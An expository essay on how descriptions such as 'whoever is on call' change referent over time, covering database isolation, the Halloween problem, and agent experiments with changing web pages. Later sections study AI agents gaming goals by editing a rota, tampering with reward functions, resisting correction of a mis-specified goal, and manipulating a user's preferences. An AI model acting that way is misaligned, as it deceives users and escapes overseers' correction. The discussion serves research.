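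Cockroach Labs argues that PostgreSQL doesn't really avoid the retry, since users have to rerun the command themselves to get the right result. The company is comparing its own product with a competitor's, but its reasoning holds for anyone who needs the whole team promoted. CockroachDB's method is also limited at this level, because it reruns the command only when it finds a changed row. If a player had joined the Gophers and none of the original three had changed, the promotion could still miss the new player. That result would at least be consistent with the promotion happening before the player joined.

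In September 2026 the same behaviour led PostgreSQL's developers to withdraw the FOR PORTION OF feature from version 19 shortly before release. The feature changed a fact for part of the period it covered, splitting the row as needed. *Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* (2026) tested it on a driver's contract with McLaren running from 2007 to the end of 2012. Session 1 changed the first three years to Ferrari, which shortened the original row and created a new one for the remaining years. Session 2 had been waiting to change 2011 to Williams, but the original row no longer covered 2011. Session 2 couldn't see the new row, which was not in its snapshot, so it changed nothing and gave no warning.

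The feature's documentation had described this problem and suggested first locking the relevant period with a separate command. Andres Freund suggested raising an error so that programs would retry. Peter Eisentraut, who withdrew the feature, did not find it convincing if using it correctly required a separate lock. Ordinary updates in PostgreSQL still follow the old rule.

### Abort and retry

Under Repeatable Read, session 2 also selects b and waits, but when session 1 commits, PostgreSQL aborts session 2 with an error, and the program is supposed to rerun its whole transaction. The new snapshot shows 10 and 11, so the second attempt deletes a.

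This matches the result of running the commands one at a time, with the addition first. But session 2 originally selected b, not a. If the user meant "hits = 10" referentially, to pick out b, the retry has deleted the wrong row. An automatic retry binds the description late, and the database cannot determine whether the user wanted that.

Repeatable Read misses some conflicts because it aborts only when two transactions try to change the same row. The manual gives the example of a table with two classes of values, 10 and 20 in class 1 and 100 and 200 in class 2. Transaction A adds up class 1 and inserts the total, 30, into class 2. Transaction B adds up class 2 and inserts the total, 300, into class 1. They don't change the same row, so both can commit. Yet if they had run one after the other, in either order, the second would have computed a total of 330.

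The same gap could leave nobody on call. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only people on the on-call rota, and each asks an agent to take them off if somebody else is covering. If both agents read a snapshot that lists both people, each agent will find that the other person is covering and remove its own user.

Serializable detects such conflicts and aborts one of the transactions. It guarantees that committed transactions have the same effect as if they had run one at a time in some order. In the 9 and 10 example, it gives the same error as Repeatable Read, and the program again has to retry.

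### Phantoms and predicate locks

An older way to prevent interference is for a transaction to lock the rows it uses, so that other transactions have to wait. Eswaran and colleagues showed why locking the rows a search finds is not enough. In their example, a bank records each account's balance in one table and each town's total in another. A transaction locks every account in Napa and adds up the balances. Before it compares the sum with Napa's recorded total, another transaction opens a new Napa account and adds the deposit to that total. The sum and the total no longer match, although the bank's records balanced both before and after the new account was added.

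The new account is a phantom, a row that matches the search but wasn't among the matches when the transaction ran the search. An existing row can also become a phantom if it changes, as when an account moves from St. Helena to Napa or the rota changes at a handover. An agent that locked Ana's record at 09:01 would not have stopped Ben's record from later matching "on call".

Eswaran and colleagues proposed locking the description. A predicate lock on "location = Napa" covers every row that fits or could fit. While a transaction holds it, no other transaction can insert, change or delete a Napa account, or move an account into Napa. A transaction can also check that no row fits and hold the lock to keep it that way.

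Two predicate locks conflict if a row could fit both descriptions, even if no such row exists, and at least one of the locks is for writing. "Napa" and "Sonoma" don't conflict, since no account is in both towns, but "Napa" and "balance over 500" do, since a Napa account could hold 501. No algorithm can always decide whether two arbitrary descriptions overlap, so the proposal allows only combinations of simple comparisons, such as "town is Napa" or "balance is below 500". If a description is too complicated, the transaction locks a broader one that includes it.

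Their descriptions must also be testable on each row separately. "On call" is, if the rota has a column for it, but "the newest report" isn't, because whether a report is newest depends on the others. To keep report A the newest, an agent would have to lock the range "reports saved at or after the time of A", which includes reports that nobody has written yet.

A transaction also must not take a new lock once it has released one. Suppose an agent locks the reports, notes that A is the newest, releases that lock and then locks the rota. If, after the release but before the second lock, a colleague saves B and Ana then hands over to Ben, the agent will pair A with Ben, even though B was already the newest report when Ben's shift began.

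Real databases approximate predicate locks. In the 2009 discussion, Grittner said that the database Sybase locked the index range that a search had covered, or the whole table if there was no index. PostgreSQL's Serializable level uses predicate locks that don't block other transactions. They record what each transaction has read, so the database can detect when another transaction's change would have altered the answer.

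### Static, keyset-driven and dynamic cursors

A program often works through query results one row at a time, using a cursor to keep its place. Minutes may pass between the first row and the last. Some database systems, including Microsoft's SQL Server, offer three kinds of cursor, which differ in how they handle changes made during that time.

Suppose an agent is answering open complaints. At 10:00 it opens a cursor that finds complaints 1, 2 and 3. While it answers complaint 1, a customer adds a sentence to complaint 2, a colleague closes complaint 3, and complaint 4 arrives.

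| Cursor | Policy | Complaint 2 | Complaint 3 | Complaint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Freeze everything at 10:00 | Old text | Still shown as open | Not shown |
| Keyset-driven | Fix the members but read fresh values | New text | Shown as closed | Not shown |
| Dynamic | Search again as it goes | New text | Not shown | Shown |

A static cursor suits a report on how things stood at 10:00, but an agent that used it to reply to complaints would also reply to any that a colleague had closed since then. A dynamic cursor suits a queue that the agent has to keep clear, though the list may never end. It can also return rows that the program itself has just changed, which can cause what programmers call the Halloween problem.

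A keyset-driven cursor binds to its rows at the start by storing their keys, then uses those keys to fetch the rows' current values later. If someone has deleted a row, the cursor reports it missing. Changing a row's key also looks like a deletion, so surrogate keys work better here than email addresses. The cursor keeps rows that no longer match the original search, and the program must decide how to treat them. For a manager who says "deal with this morning's open complaints", this may be the best of the three, provided that the agent rechecks the status of complaint 3 before replying to it.

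SQL also lets a program change the "current row" of a cursor without describing that row. PostgreSQL normally forbids combining this with another WHERE condition. FOR PORTION OF, a feature the developers later withdrew, adds an implicit condition. Because it was unclear how this condition should interact with the cursor, *Forbid FOR PORTION OF with WHERE CURRENT OF* (Eisentraut, 2026) extended the ban to that feature in June 2026. A command combining the two would identify its target by both position and description, and after a change these might no longer match the same row.

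### Checking for conflict before committing

Locks make sense when conflicts are common, but when conflicts are rare it can be more efficient to let transactions run without locks and check for conflicts at the end. H. T. Kung and John Robinson described this approach, called optimistic concurrency control, in 1981. Each transaction works on private copies of the data. Before it commits, the database compares what the transaction read with what other transactions have written since it began. If the two overlap, the database discards the copies and restarts the transaction. Otherwise, its changes become visible to everyone.

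The comparison has to cover the search as well as the rows it returned. Suppose an agent sending the newest report reads report A at version 3, then checks just before sending that A is still at version 3. The check passes because nobody has changed A, but a colleague has saved report B, so A is no longer the newest. This is the phantom problem again, and the agent can catch it only by repeating the search.

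Optimistic control also works better with short transactions. A transaction that runs for ten minutes gives others ten minutes to change something it has read, and if it has to restart each time, it may never finish. PostgreSQL's Serializable level has a similar drawback, and the manual advises programmers to put no more into a transaction than necessary.

### Which "now"?

Many descriptions depend on the current time. If a rota lists each shift's start and end, "whoever is on call" means the person whose shift includes now. *Does anyone really know what time it is?* (2018) describes several PostgreSQL functions that return the time. The function now() returns the time the transaction started, so its value stays the same until the transaction ends. statement_timestamp() returns the time the current command started, and clock_timestamp() returns the actual time at each call. The article recommends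 either of the first two for a WHERE clause, because a value that stays constant during a command works properly with indexes.

A running clock can also make the answer wrong. If a search reads Ben's row at 09:01:59, before his shift begins, and Ana's row at 09:02:01, after hers ends, it finds nobody on call. If it reads the rows in the opposite order, it finds two people.

PostgreSQL deliberately keeps now() fixed during a transaction so that all the transaction's changes can have the same time stamp. In a long transaction, however, that time can be older than the data a query reads. For example, if a Read Committed transaction opens at 09:00 and searches at 09:04 for the newest report and the person whose shift includes now(), the search reads a snapshot taken at 09:04 and finds report B. But now() still returns 09:00, so the person it finds is Ana.

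In PostgreSQL, punctuation alone can determine whether a column's default value is bound early or late. The database fills in this value automatically when someone adds a row. If the default is now(), each row gets the time of its own transaction. If the default is the timestamp 'now', in quotation marks, PostgreSQL computes the value when it creates the table, and every later row gets that same time.

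*On the Semantics of “Now” in Databases* (Clifford, Dyreson and colleagues, 1997) discusses what it would mean to store "now" in a table. One of its records shows that Jane has been an assistant professor from 1 June until now. A fixed end date would need changing every day, and an end date of "forever" would imply that she will never leave the job. A stored "now" avoids both problems, but the record's meaning changes while its contents stay the same. A query on 10 July about whether Jane is employed on 11 July returns no. The same query on 12 July returns yes, although nobody has updated the record.

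Clifford and colleagues therefore separated the time at which someone asks a question from the reference time, the time from whose standpoint the database answers it. Before the search begins, an operation called bind replaces every stored "now" with a reference time that the person asking has to state. For example, someone might ask on 5 June who will be employed on 7 June. If they bind "now" to 5 June, the answer leaves out Jane, because her record then ends on that day. If they bind it to 7 June, the answer includes her, on the assumption that nobody joins or leaves in between.

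They also pointed out that a stored "now" assumes people update records promptly. If the university may take three days to record a departure, the database can show for certain only that Jane was employed three days ago. They proposed end times such as "now minus 3 days" to express this. Similarly, if staff sometimes record a handover ten minutes late, an agent that reads the rota at 09:04 can know for certain only who was on call at 08:54.

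Changing a record that ends "now" also raises the question of what "now" refers to. *Modification Semantics in Now-Relative Databases*, by Torp, Jensen and Snodgrass, gives the example of Joe, who has worked in the shoe department from some past date until now. Somebody moves him to the toy department for a period that began last week and ends next week. A pessimist would not extend the move into next week, because Joe might lose his job tomorrow, while an optimist would extend it and then return him to shoes. A third option is to replace "now" with today's date before making the change, which ends the move today. Torp and colleagues preferred to let the move cover exactly the days on which Joe turns out to be employed, but they had to invent new kinds of end time to record this.

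### A standard for a whole task

These rules suggest a way to judge an agent's result. Serializability, the guarantee of the strictest isolation level, requires that transactions have the same effect as if they had run one at a time in some order. That order doesn't have to match the order in which they actually ran. A system could therefore answer every read-only search from yesterday's data and still be serializable.

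Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing's 1990 definition of linearizability adds the missing limit by requiring each operation to appear to take effect at a single instant between when a program requests it and when it finishes. Their definition covers operations on individual objects, but the 09:00 instruction involves a rota and a set of reports. Combining the two ideas gives the single-instant standard, under which the result of a task should match what would have happened if the agent had done the whole task at one instant between the instruction and the action.

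With r for "the newest report" and p for "whoever is on call", sending report x to person y meets the standard if there is a time t, from 09:00 to 09:04, such that:

x = r(t) and y = p(t)

| Delivery | When the pair was correct |
|---|---|
| A to Ana | From 09:00 until 09:02 |
| A to Ben | From 09:02 until 09:03 |
| B to Ben | From 09:03 onwards |
| B to Ana | Never |

Ana's shift ended a minute before anyone saved B, but an agent could easily send B to Ana by storing her account number at 09:01 and attaching whatever file is at latest.pdf when it sends the message. The long PostgreSQL transaction above produces the same pair because it uses an old clock time with new data.

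The order of events determines which mixtures fail. If the colleague had saved B at 09:01:30, before the handover, sending B to Ana would have been correct for thirty seconds and sending A to Ben would never have been correct. An agent that always binds the report early and the recipient late would send A to Ben in either case, so it would meet the standard with the original order and fail with this one.

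The database errors also fail this standard. In the 9 and 10 example, deleting nothing is wrong at every instant because some row always has the value 10. In Wahl's example, an empty answer is wrong at every instant because the table always contains a row.

One objection is that the manager may have wanted B sent to Ana, if they used "whoever is on call" referentially, to mean Ana. Then p should be the constant Ana, and B to Ana matches every instant from 09:03. The manager could also have explicitly asked for the newest report at sending time to go to whoever was on call at 09:00. So the standard applies only to descriptions that are supposed to share a time, and only after the agent has settled which phrases stand for particular things. It also doesn't suit an order whose result has to be right on completion.

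Meeting the standard does not make a result more useful than one that fails. At 09:04, A to Ana passes even though both parts are out of date, while B to Ana fails with only one part out of date. Neither result would satisfy a manager who just wanted the latest report to reach somebody on duty. The kind of failure seen in B to Ana matters most when the two parts have to fit together, as when an agent quotes a customer this month's price under last month's terms.

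The standard also allows any of three deliveries. Eswaran and colleagues made the same point about databases with the example of passengers requesting seats on a flight. A correct system never sells a seat twice or turns a passenger away while a seat is free, but different correct runs may put the passengers in different seats. The airline would accept any of these results, but a manager who wanted Ben to have B would not be satisfied with a delivery of A to Ana.

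Databases can enforce their guarantees because they control the data. They can make one program wait for another and undo a transaction before anyone sees its results. An agent that reads a rota from one service and a report from another usually has no snapshot covering both. Even if the rota had predicate locks, holding one for three minutes while a language model worked out its next step would delay Ben's shift. The agent also can't roll back a message once Ana has read it.

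Repeating a lookup is easier, since reading changes nothing. The agent can read the rota, find the newest report, and read the rota again. If the rota has a version number and it hasn't changed, Ana was on call when the agent found the report, so the report and recipient were both correct at that moment. If the number has changed, the agent can start over. This is enough to find a matching pair, but not to reserve anything. To book the last seat on a flight, the agent needs the airline's system to check that the seat is free and book it in a single step.

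## When the agent's own actions change what the description picks out

In the examples so far, someone other than the agent changed the facts, as when Ana handed over to Ben or a colleague saved a report. The agent can also change them itself. Compressing the newest file creates a newer one, and paying the oldest unpaid invoice makes another invoice the oldest unpaid one. Keeping other programs away from the data doesn't prevent this, because the agent's own action causes the change.

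### The Halloween problem

In the mid-1970s, an IBM team in San Jose was building System R, an experimental database that led to IBM's SQL products. Donald Chamberlin, who designed SQL with Ray Boyce, tells the story in *An Interview with Donald D. Chamberlin* (Frana, 2001).

Pat Selinger and Morton Astrahan were working out how a database system should give a 10 percent raise to every employee earning less than $25,000. An efficient plan was to go through an index that listed employees by salary, starting with the lowest paid. But each raise moved the employee further along the list. An employee on $10,000 would go up to $11,000, and the system would then reach the same employee again, find a salary still below $25,000, and give another raise.

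Someone who starts on salary s keeps getting raises until s × 1.1ⁿ is at least 25,000, where n is the number of raises.

| Starting salary | Intended salary | Raises under the faulty plan | Final salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $11,000 | 10 | $25,937 |
| $15,000 | $16,500 | 6 | $26,573 |
| $20,000 | $22,000 | 3 | $26,620 |
| $24,000 | $26,400 | 1 | $26,400 |

The employee who started on $24,000 ends up earning less than two colleagues who started lower, even though every raise went to someone who fitted the description at the time.

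Selinger and Astrahan noticed the problem on Halloween, so the team named it after the day and left it until the following week. *The Halloween Problem* (Jaffray, 2023) gives the usual date of 1976, although Chamberlin remembered the day as a Friday and Halloween fell on a Sunday that year. Jaffray calls the problem an isolation anomaly "with yourself", because a single command interferes with its own search.

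The problem threatened the main idea behind System R. Ted Codd, the IBM researcher who proposed relational databases, wanted people to state what they were looking for and let the computer plan the search. The choice of plan wasn't supposed to affect the answer, but here it did, because a search in order of name would have given each employee one raise.

Chamberlin recalled that the team wanted to stop the system from searching by an index on the field it was changing. A more general solution is to collect the targets first and then change them:

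1. Find every employee who earns less than $25,000, and store their identifiers.
2. Give each stored employee one raise.

This binds the whole set early. Visiting each person only once would not always be enough. Suppose the instruction is to give a raise to everyone who earns less than their manager. Dina earns $50,000 and her manager earns $60,000. Eli, who reports to Dina, earns $52,000. If the database reaches Dina first, her salary rises to $55,000 and Eli now qualifies. If it reaches Eli first, he doesn't get a raise. When the database collects the targets before changing any salaries, only Dina gets a raise, whatever the order.

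An agent told to "compress the newest file" finds log.txt and creates log.txt.gz, which is now the newest file. If the connection drops before the agent receives confirmation, it may start again from the instruction and compress log.txt.gz. If the instruction was "compress the newest file, then delete the original", an agent that looks up the newest file again before deleting will delete the compressed copy. Storing the path log.txt at the start prevents both errors.

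Some goals require the agent to remember what the description picked out at the start. *Leap Before You Look*, a paper on the planning program PUCCINI, gives the example of finding the file named paper.tex and renaming it kr.tex, and says that most planners cannot express this goal. If the agent succeeds, no file is named paper.tex, so a final check that searches for the old name will find nothing.

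### When the agent should follow the change

With other goals, the agent should move on to the new target. If an agent is told to "keep emptying the fullest bin", emptying one bin makes another the fullest, and the agent should empty that one next.

An agent told once to "empty the fullest bin" should normally stop after emptying one bin. But if it checks its work by asking whether the fullest bin is empty, it will keep going until every bin is empty, because emptying one bin makes another the fullest.

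The pay order specifies one raise of 10 percent for each person, whereas the bin order describes a condition to maintain, so emptying each new fullest bin is part of the same job. If the company had ordered its staff to raise everyone's pay to at least $25,000, searching again after each raise would have been reasonable. Asking whether the description states the reason for acting would not reliably separate the two kinds of goal. A bin needs emptying because it is full, so the next full bin needs emptying too, but low pay may equally be the reason for the raise, and an employee on $11,000 is still badly paid.

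An agent that rechecks what its goal refers to after each action also needs some way to finish or catch up. An agent emptying bins can keep up unless people fill them faster than it empties them. But an agent compressing every file in a folder will never finish if it searches the folder again after each one, because each compression creates a new file to compress.

### Changing which thing fits

In the cases above, the agent's actions change, as a side effect, what the description refers to. An agent can also change this deliberately to achieve its goal. If the goal is "make the D be P", the agent can give the current D the property P, or it can make something that is already P into the D.

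Suppose a manager says at 09:05, "Make sure that whoever is on call at ten has read report A." Ben is on call and hasn't read it. Ana read it before her shift ended. The agent can get Ben to read the report, or it can edit the rota so that Ana is on call at ten.

The argument that late binding gives the agent a reason to edit the rota has five premises:

1. The agent succeeds if the person on call at 10:00 has read the report, whoever that is.
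2. The agent can affect who is on call at 10:00.
3. Ana has already read the report.
4. Putting Ana on call is easier or more certain to work than getting Ben to read the report.
5. The agent prefers easier and more certain ways to succeed, and nothing else it cares about counts against editing the rota.

If all five premises are true, the agent has a reason to put Ana back on call. This doesn't show that real agents would do so. The fifth premise is most open to doubt, since a well-trained agent should realise that the manager doesn't want the rota changed. The second is false if the agent can't influence the rota.

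Early binding removes the first premise. If "whoever is on call" stands for Ben from 09:05, only Ben's reading counts, and editing the rota does not help the agent meet the goal. But the binding has to happen when the manager speaks. If it happened at the agent's first lookup, the agent could edit the rota before looking.

Early binding also has a drawback. If Carla takes over as scheduled at 09:30, the agent still pursues Ben, who has gone home, and Carla starts dealing with problems without having read the report. Early binding also doesn't prevent shortcuts with the other half of the goal, such as opening the report on Ben's screen and counting that as reading it.

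A compromise is to keep late binding but forbid the agent to change the rota. PUCCINI's goal language has a "hands-off" annotation that prohibits the agent from changing a given property. Under such a rule, the agent has to get the report to Carla after she takes over, but can't put Ana on call instead. However, the rule also blocks changes the manager might welcome, such as replacing Ben if he falls ill. It also may not cover indirect influence, such as persuading Ana to ask for her shift back.

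The description could instead refer to whoever would have been on call at ten if the agent had done nothing. Then the agent can't change whom it refers to by editing the rota or persuading Ana. But the agent has to predict who that would have been, and the person it predicts may not be the one actually on call.

### When the description is "what the user wants"

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He specified that he meant this de dicto.

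In Christiano's example, A thinks H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because it is trying to do what H wants, even though it is wrong about what that is. On the de re reading, A would not meet the definition, since buying apples is not what H wants. Christiano's definition concerns A's motives and leaves out its knowledge and ability. He accepted that a broader definition, or the de re reading, could also be defensible.

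The de dicto reading lets A correct its mistake. If A learns that H prefers oranges, it has a reason to buy oranges instead, whereas an agent whose goal was to buy apples would still buy apples. A should also try to find out what H wants when the decision matters enough to justify interrupting H.

In the online discussion *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*, a commenter describes a robot that has learned only "human wants cookie". The commenter thinks this is not enough for the robot to help anyone, because it might pursue cookies as single-mindedly as the imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips.

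As with the mayor of Kenai, however, a de dicto reading doesn't settle which time the description applies to. "What H wants" may mean what H wants when sending A to the shop or what H wants when A returns. If it means the latter, A can also succeed by buying apples and persuading H to prefer them.

Most people would probably say that an assistant that did this was not trying to do what H wanted. But the definition doesn't specify which changes in H's wishes count, or whether A may cause them. Christiano acknowledged that "what H wants" needed clarifying, and considered it a harder notion than "trying".

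### Judging the future by present or later goals

The same choice arises for an agent's own goals. Researchers often represent these goals as a utility or reward function, which scores each outcome. If an agent can change this function, it matters whether the agent judges its future by its current function or its later one.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine an agent that plays chess by typing commands. Its reward at each step is between 0 and 1, depending on whether its moves are legal and who wins. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The paper compares three agents:

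- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the function it will have then, so it types the command. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, a constant score of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which no amount of good chess can beat.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its present function but overlooks how the change would affect its later behaviour. It has no preference either way, so it may damage itself by accident.
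- A "realistic" agent uses its present function and predicts its later behaviour correctly. It foresees that an agent with a guaranteed score of 1 would stop trying to win, so it doesn't type the command.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent will not change its utility function if it judges changes by its current function and makes only those that bring a strict gain. Everitt, Filan and colleagues later proved that realistic agents make only harmless changes even if a strict gain isn't required. But such an agent also protects a goal that its designers specified wrongly, and will resist their attempts to correct that goal. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, the agent has a reason to stop learning.

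A later paper shows how an agent might accept correction. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. Its reward is:

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the reward function should have θ_diamond = 1 and θ_rock = −1. The agent starts with a reward function that wrongly rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the values, but the agent can also change them by standing on certain other squares.

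| How the agent judges the future | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the function in force at each later step | Sets both values to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present function, allowing for how a change would affect its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present function, ignoring how a change would affect its later actions | Doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
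| By the function the user intends, which it tries to learn | Visits the user as soon as possible and collects diamonds |

The third agent binds its goal afresh at each step. It neither seeks nor resists a change if its reward depends only on the state of the world and its reward function has no direct effect on that state. However, it can act inconsistently, pushing rocks into the area and later removing them to make room for diamonds. It also does nothing to protect a correct reward function from accidents.

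The fourth agent is close to Christiano's de dicto ideal. It treats the user's intention as a fact to discover, one that its own actions cannot change. However, it may seek information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user forcefully. It can also ignore a genuine correction if it wrongly concludes that the correction is not evidence of what the user intends.

### Preferences that an assistant can influence

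People's preferences can change, including in response to an assistant's actions. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly because of what the AI does.

In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now scores each exposure at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he would score it at +100. Suppose that the AI acts three times, and count doing nothing as 0:

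- If Bob's preferences at each step count, exposing him every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI exposes him.
- If only his final preferences count, it scores 300, and even a single exposure is worthwhile.
- If only his initial preferences count, it scores −300, so the AI leaves him alone.

Using initial preferences gives the answer most people would want here, but it fails if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist. The AI would then keep exposing him to the theories and convert him back if he changed his mind.

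Using a person's initial preferences does not always stop an AI from changing them, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he took it up. An AI that served his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, although he would by then be unhappy with every step. Early binding removed the reason to edit the rota because putting Ana on call did not get Ben to read the report, but satisfying Derek's original wish also changes what he wants.

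Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and find a cost in each.

| Preferences that count | Cost |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each step | The AI may gain by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | The AI may change them in any way that raises the final score |
| Those the person has at the start | The AI may hold the person to old wishes, or make them unhappy in pursuing those wishes |
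| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't aim to improve on how they would have developed, and may still change them in harmful ways |
| Those at each step, if the AI leaves their natural development unchanged | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
| Those at the current step, with no thought for later ones | The AI is less capable, and may still do harm by offering clickbait |
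| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still lead the person away from it |
| All those the person could come to have, none of which may judge the AI's behaviour worse than inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

The last rule, ParetoUD, also requires the AI to choose an option that no other permitted option improves on. In Bob's case, it permits only inaction, because exposure is worse than inaction under one of his two possible sets of preferences.

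Carroll and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is acceptable. Suppose the −100 and +100 were Bob's scores for physiotherapy, which he hates at first and later values. The calculation would be the same, but many people would now want the AI to encourage him. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single rule can define the best behaviour in every case. They are cautiously optimistic about finding acceptable compromises, because people manage to help one another without a theory of whose preferences count.

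Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider ParetoUD too conservative and argue that influence is unavoidable and not always bad. They overstate the problem when they say that inaction always satisfies the rule, because the rule excludes inaction if some permitted option is better by one set of preferences and no worse by the others. But such an option may seldom exist, so their complaint still holds in practice.

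They propose that an AI should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being while keeping within limits on how it changes that person. One limit concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. If D_t measures that conflict at step t, and γ sets how much later conflict counts, the AI must keep the total below a tolerance ε:

Σ γᵗ D_t ≤ ε

Another limit requires that the person, looking back, endorse what happened. This limit alone would not protect Bob, because he would look back as a contented conspiracy theorist. He would also need the protections against manipulation and distorted beliefs that Kanwal and Tran call for. Someone also has to choose the tolerances, so it remains open which influence is acceptable.

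Whether an AI should follow a changed preference may depend on why it changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral preferences shift over time, suggests that an AI should follow a change that reflects better-considered views. If the person's later answers show less attention to the information presented, the AI may have reason to keep to the earlier ones. The AI would therefore need to know what caused the change, which a record of the person's choices may not show.

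*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions, social networks and differences between people. For a group, the referent of a description such as "what most users want" can change even if nobody's preferences do. An AI that serves the majority could increase the share of its users who are satisfied by driving the others away.

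## Experiments with AI agents whose targets change before they act

Since 2025, researchers have been measuring what AI agents do when something changes after they last look and before they act. Most tests use agents that operate a web browser or desktop, where the screen changes often and researchers can schedule the changes.

### How long the gap lasts

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed the check-to-act gap for an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 across ten tasks from OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite this average for OSWorld in general, although it comes from ten tasks and one model.

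Agents that call tools directly can be faster. *Mind the Gap* reports that GPT-4o, a now outdated OpenAI model, averaged 1.77 seconds between two linked tool calls.

How much a gap matters depends on how often the facts change. If relevant changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, the chance that at least one falls within a gap of Δ seconds is:

1 − e^(−λΔ)

With one relevant change a minute, the chances are as follows. The last three rows include gaps from two experiments described below.

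| Setting | Gap | Chance of a change during the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop task, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.51 s | 10.3% |
| Two linked tool calls, GPT-4o | 1.77 s | 2.9% |
| The same calls merged into one tool | 0.08 s | 0.1% |
| Web page, while the model plans | about 10 s | 15.4% |
| Web page, after a check just before acting | 0.13 s | 0.2% |

A rota that changes every eight hours is much safer, because a gap of 6.51 seconds has about a 0.02 percent chance of including a handover. But these measurements cover a single step. The agent in the 09:00 case looked up Ana and used the result three minutes later, which raises the chance to about 0.6 percent. The gap is even longer for an agent that stores a target and uses it an hour later, and none of these timings include it.

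### Shifted targets and lapsed conditions

The researchers behind *Atomicity for Agents* tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed while the model was planning. They defined the fault as a single action that has different targets at the two times:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here s_c is the state of the page when the agent looks, s_u is its state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s.

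The researchers tested ten agents on 14 cases, nine on pages they had built and five on real websites such as eBay and Yahoo Finance. Every agent failed at least nine cases. The seven that click at screen positions failed all 14, while the three that act on page elements avoided every failure caused by a shifting layout.

| What changed | Cases | Failures, seven agents that click at positions | Failures, three agents that act on elements |
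|---|---|---|---|
| Something else took the target's place on the screen | 5 | 35 of 35 | 0 of 15 |
| A value on the page changed | 7 | 49 of 49 | 21 of 21 |
| A login code or puzzle expired | 2 | 14 of 14 | 6 of 6 |

Only the first row consists of shifted targets. In one, the instruction is to open advertisement A, but the page rotates to advertisement B before the click. The user still wants A, but the agent's stored screen position now refers to B, so a better identifier solves the problem. One agent, Midscene, read the page's structure but still clicked at positions, and it failed like the other agents that did so.

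Most cases in the second row involve conditions that stop being true before the agent acts. For example, an agent has to buy a ticket if the price is at most $600, but the price rises from $500 to $700 while the model is planning. The agent has still identified the right ticket, so a better identifier wouldn't help. The definition covers this case only because it counts a value as a target. The definition fits the expired codes less well, since the agent submits the same code it saw and only the code's validity has changed.

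Two cases in the second row are closer to the 09:00 problem. The agent has to report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin from a live website. "The current price" refers to a new number every few seconds, and the agent fails if the number on the page has changed by the time it answers. All ten agents failed both cases. The standard is strict, because a person reading a price aloud could also fail it, and most people who ask for a price would accept one that is a few seconds old.

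On the purpose-built pages, the researchers timed each change to occur after the agent observed the page but before it acted. The failure rates therefore show that these agents had little protection against badly timed changes, but not how often such changes happen in ordinary use.

### Checking again before acting

Revalidation means checking again, just before acting, that the target still exists and still fits. *Atomicity for Agents* added a version of this check to a sample agent released by OpenAI, which had failed all 14 cases. While the model planned, a monitor recorded changes to the page's content and layout. If it had recorded any by the time the agent was ready to act, the system cancelled the action and alerted the user.

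A case counted as a failure if any of its ten runs went wrong. Without the monitor, the agent failed every case, and warning it in its instructions to be careful about page changes made no measurable difference. With the monitor, it failed none, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

About 0.13 seconds still passed between the check and the action. Page changes timed to fall within that gap did so in two of 1,000 trials with one timing method and three of 1,000 with another.

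The result means that the agent never acted wrongly, not that it completed its tasks. Cancelling is right when a fare has passed the user's limit, but it is less helpful when advertisement A has only moved on the page and the agent could still click it. The researchers acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can also stop the agent. A page monitor also misses changes made elsewhere. If the rota changes in another system at 09:02, the email page the agent has open may stay the same.

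Deciding which changes matter is difficult. Su and colleagues tested a simpler check, proposed by Xu, that looks for changes in the screen around the target before each click. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, it lowered the success rate from 39.5 to 33.3 percent with a large model and from 34.7 to 32.0 percent with a smaller one. According to Su and colleagues, this happened because the check can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong.

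The NightWatch system uses a second, very small model to watch the screen while the main model works. The small model answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether a dialog box has appeared and whether the element the agent is about to click is still there. The system then applies simple rules to the answers to decide whether to interrupt the main model's reasoning, cancel its pending action or end its wait for a page to load.

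In one run, the agent had to click a cyan square in a colour-matching game. The squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click, so it would have landed on an orange square. NightWatch cancelled the click. The agent then chose again from the current screen and completed the task.

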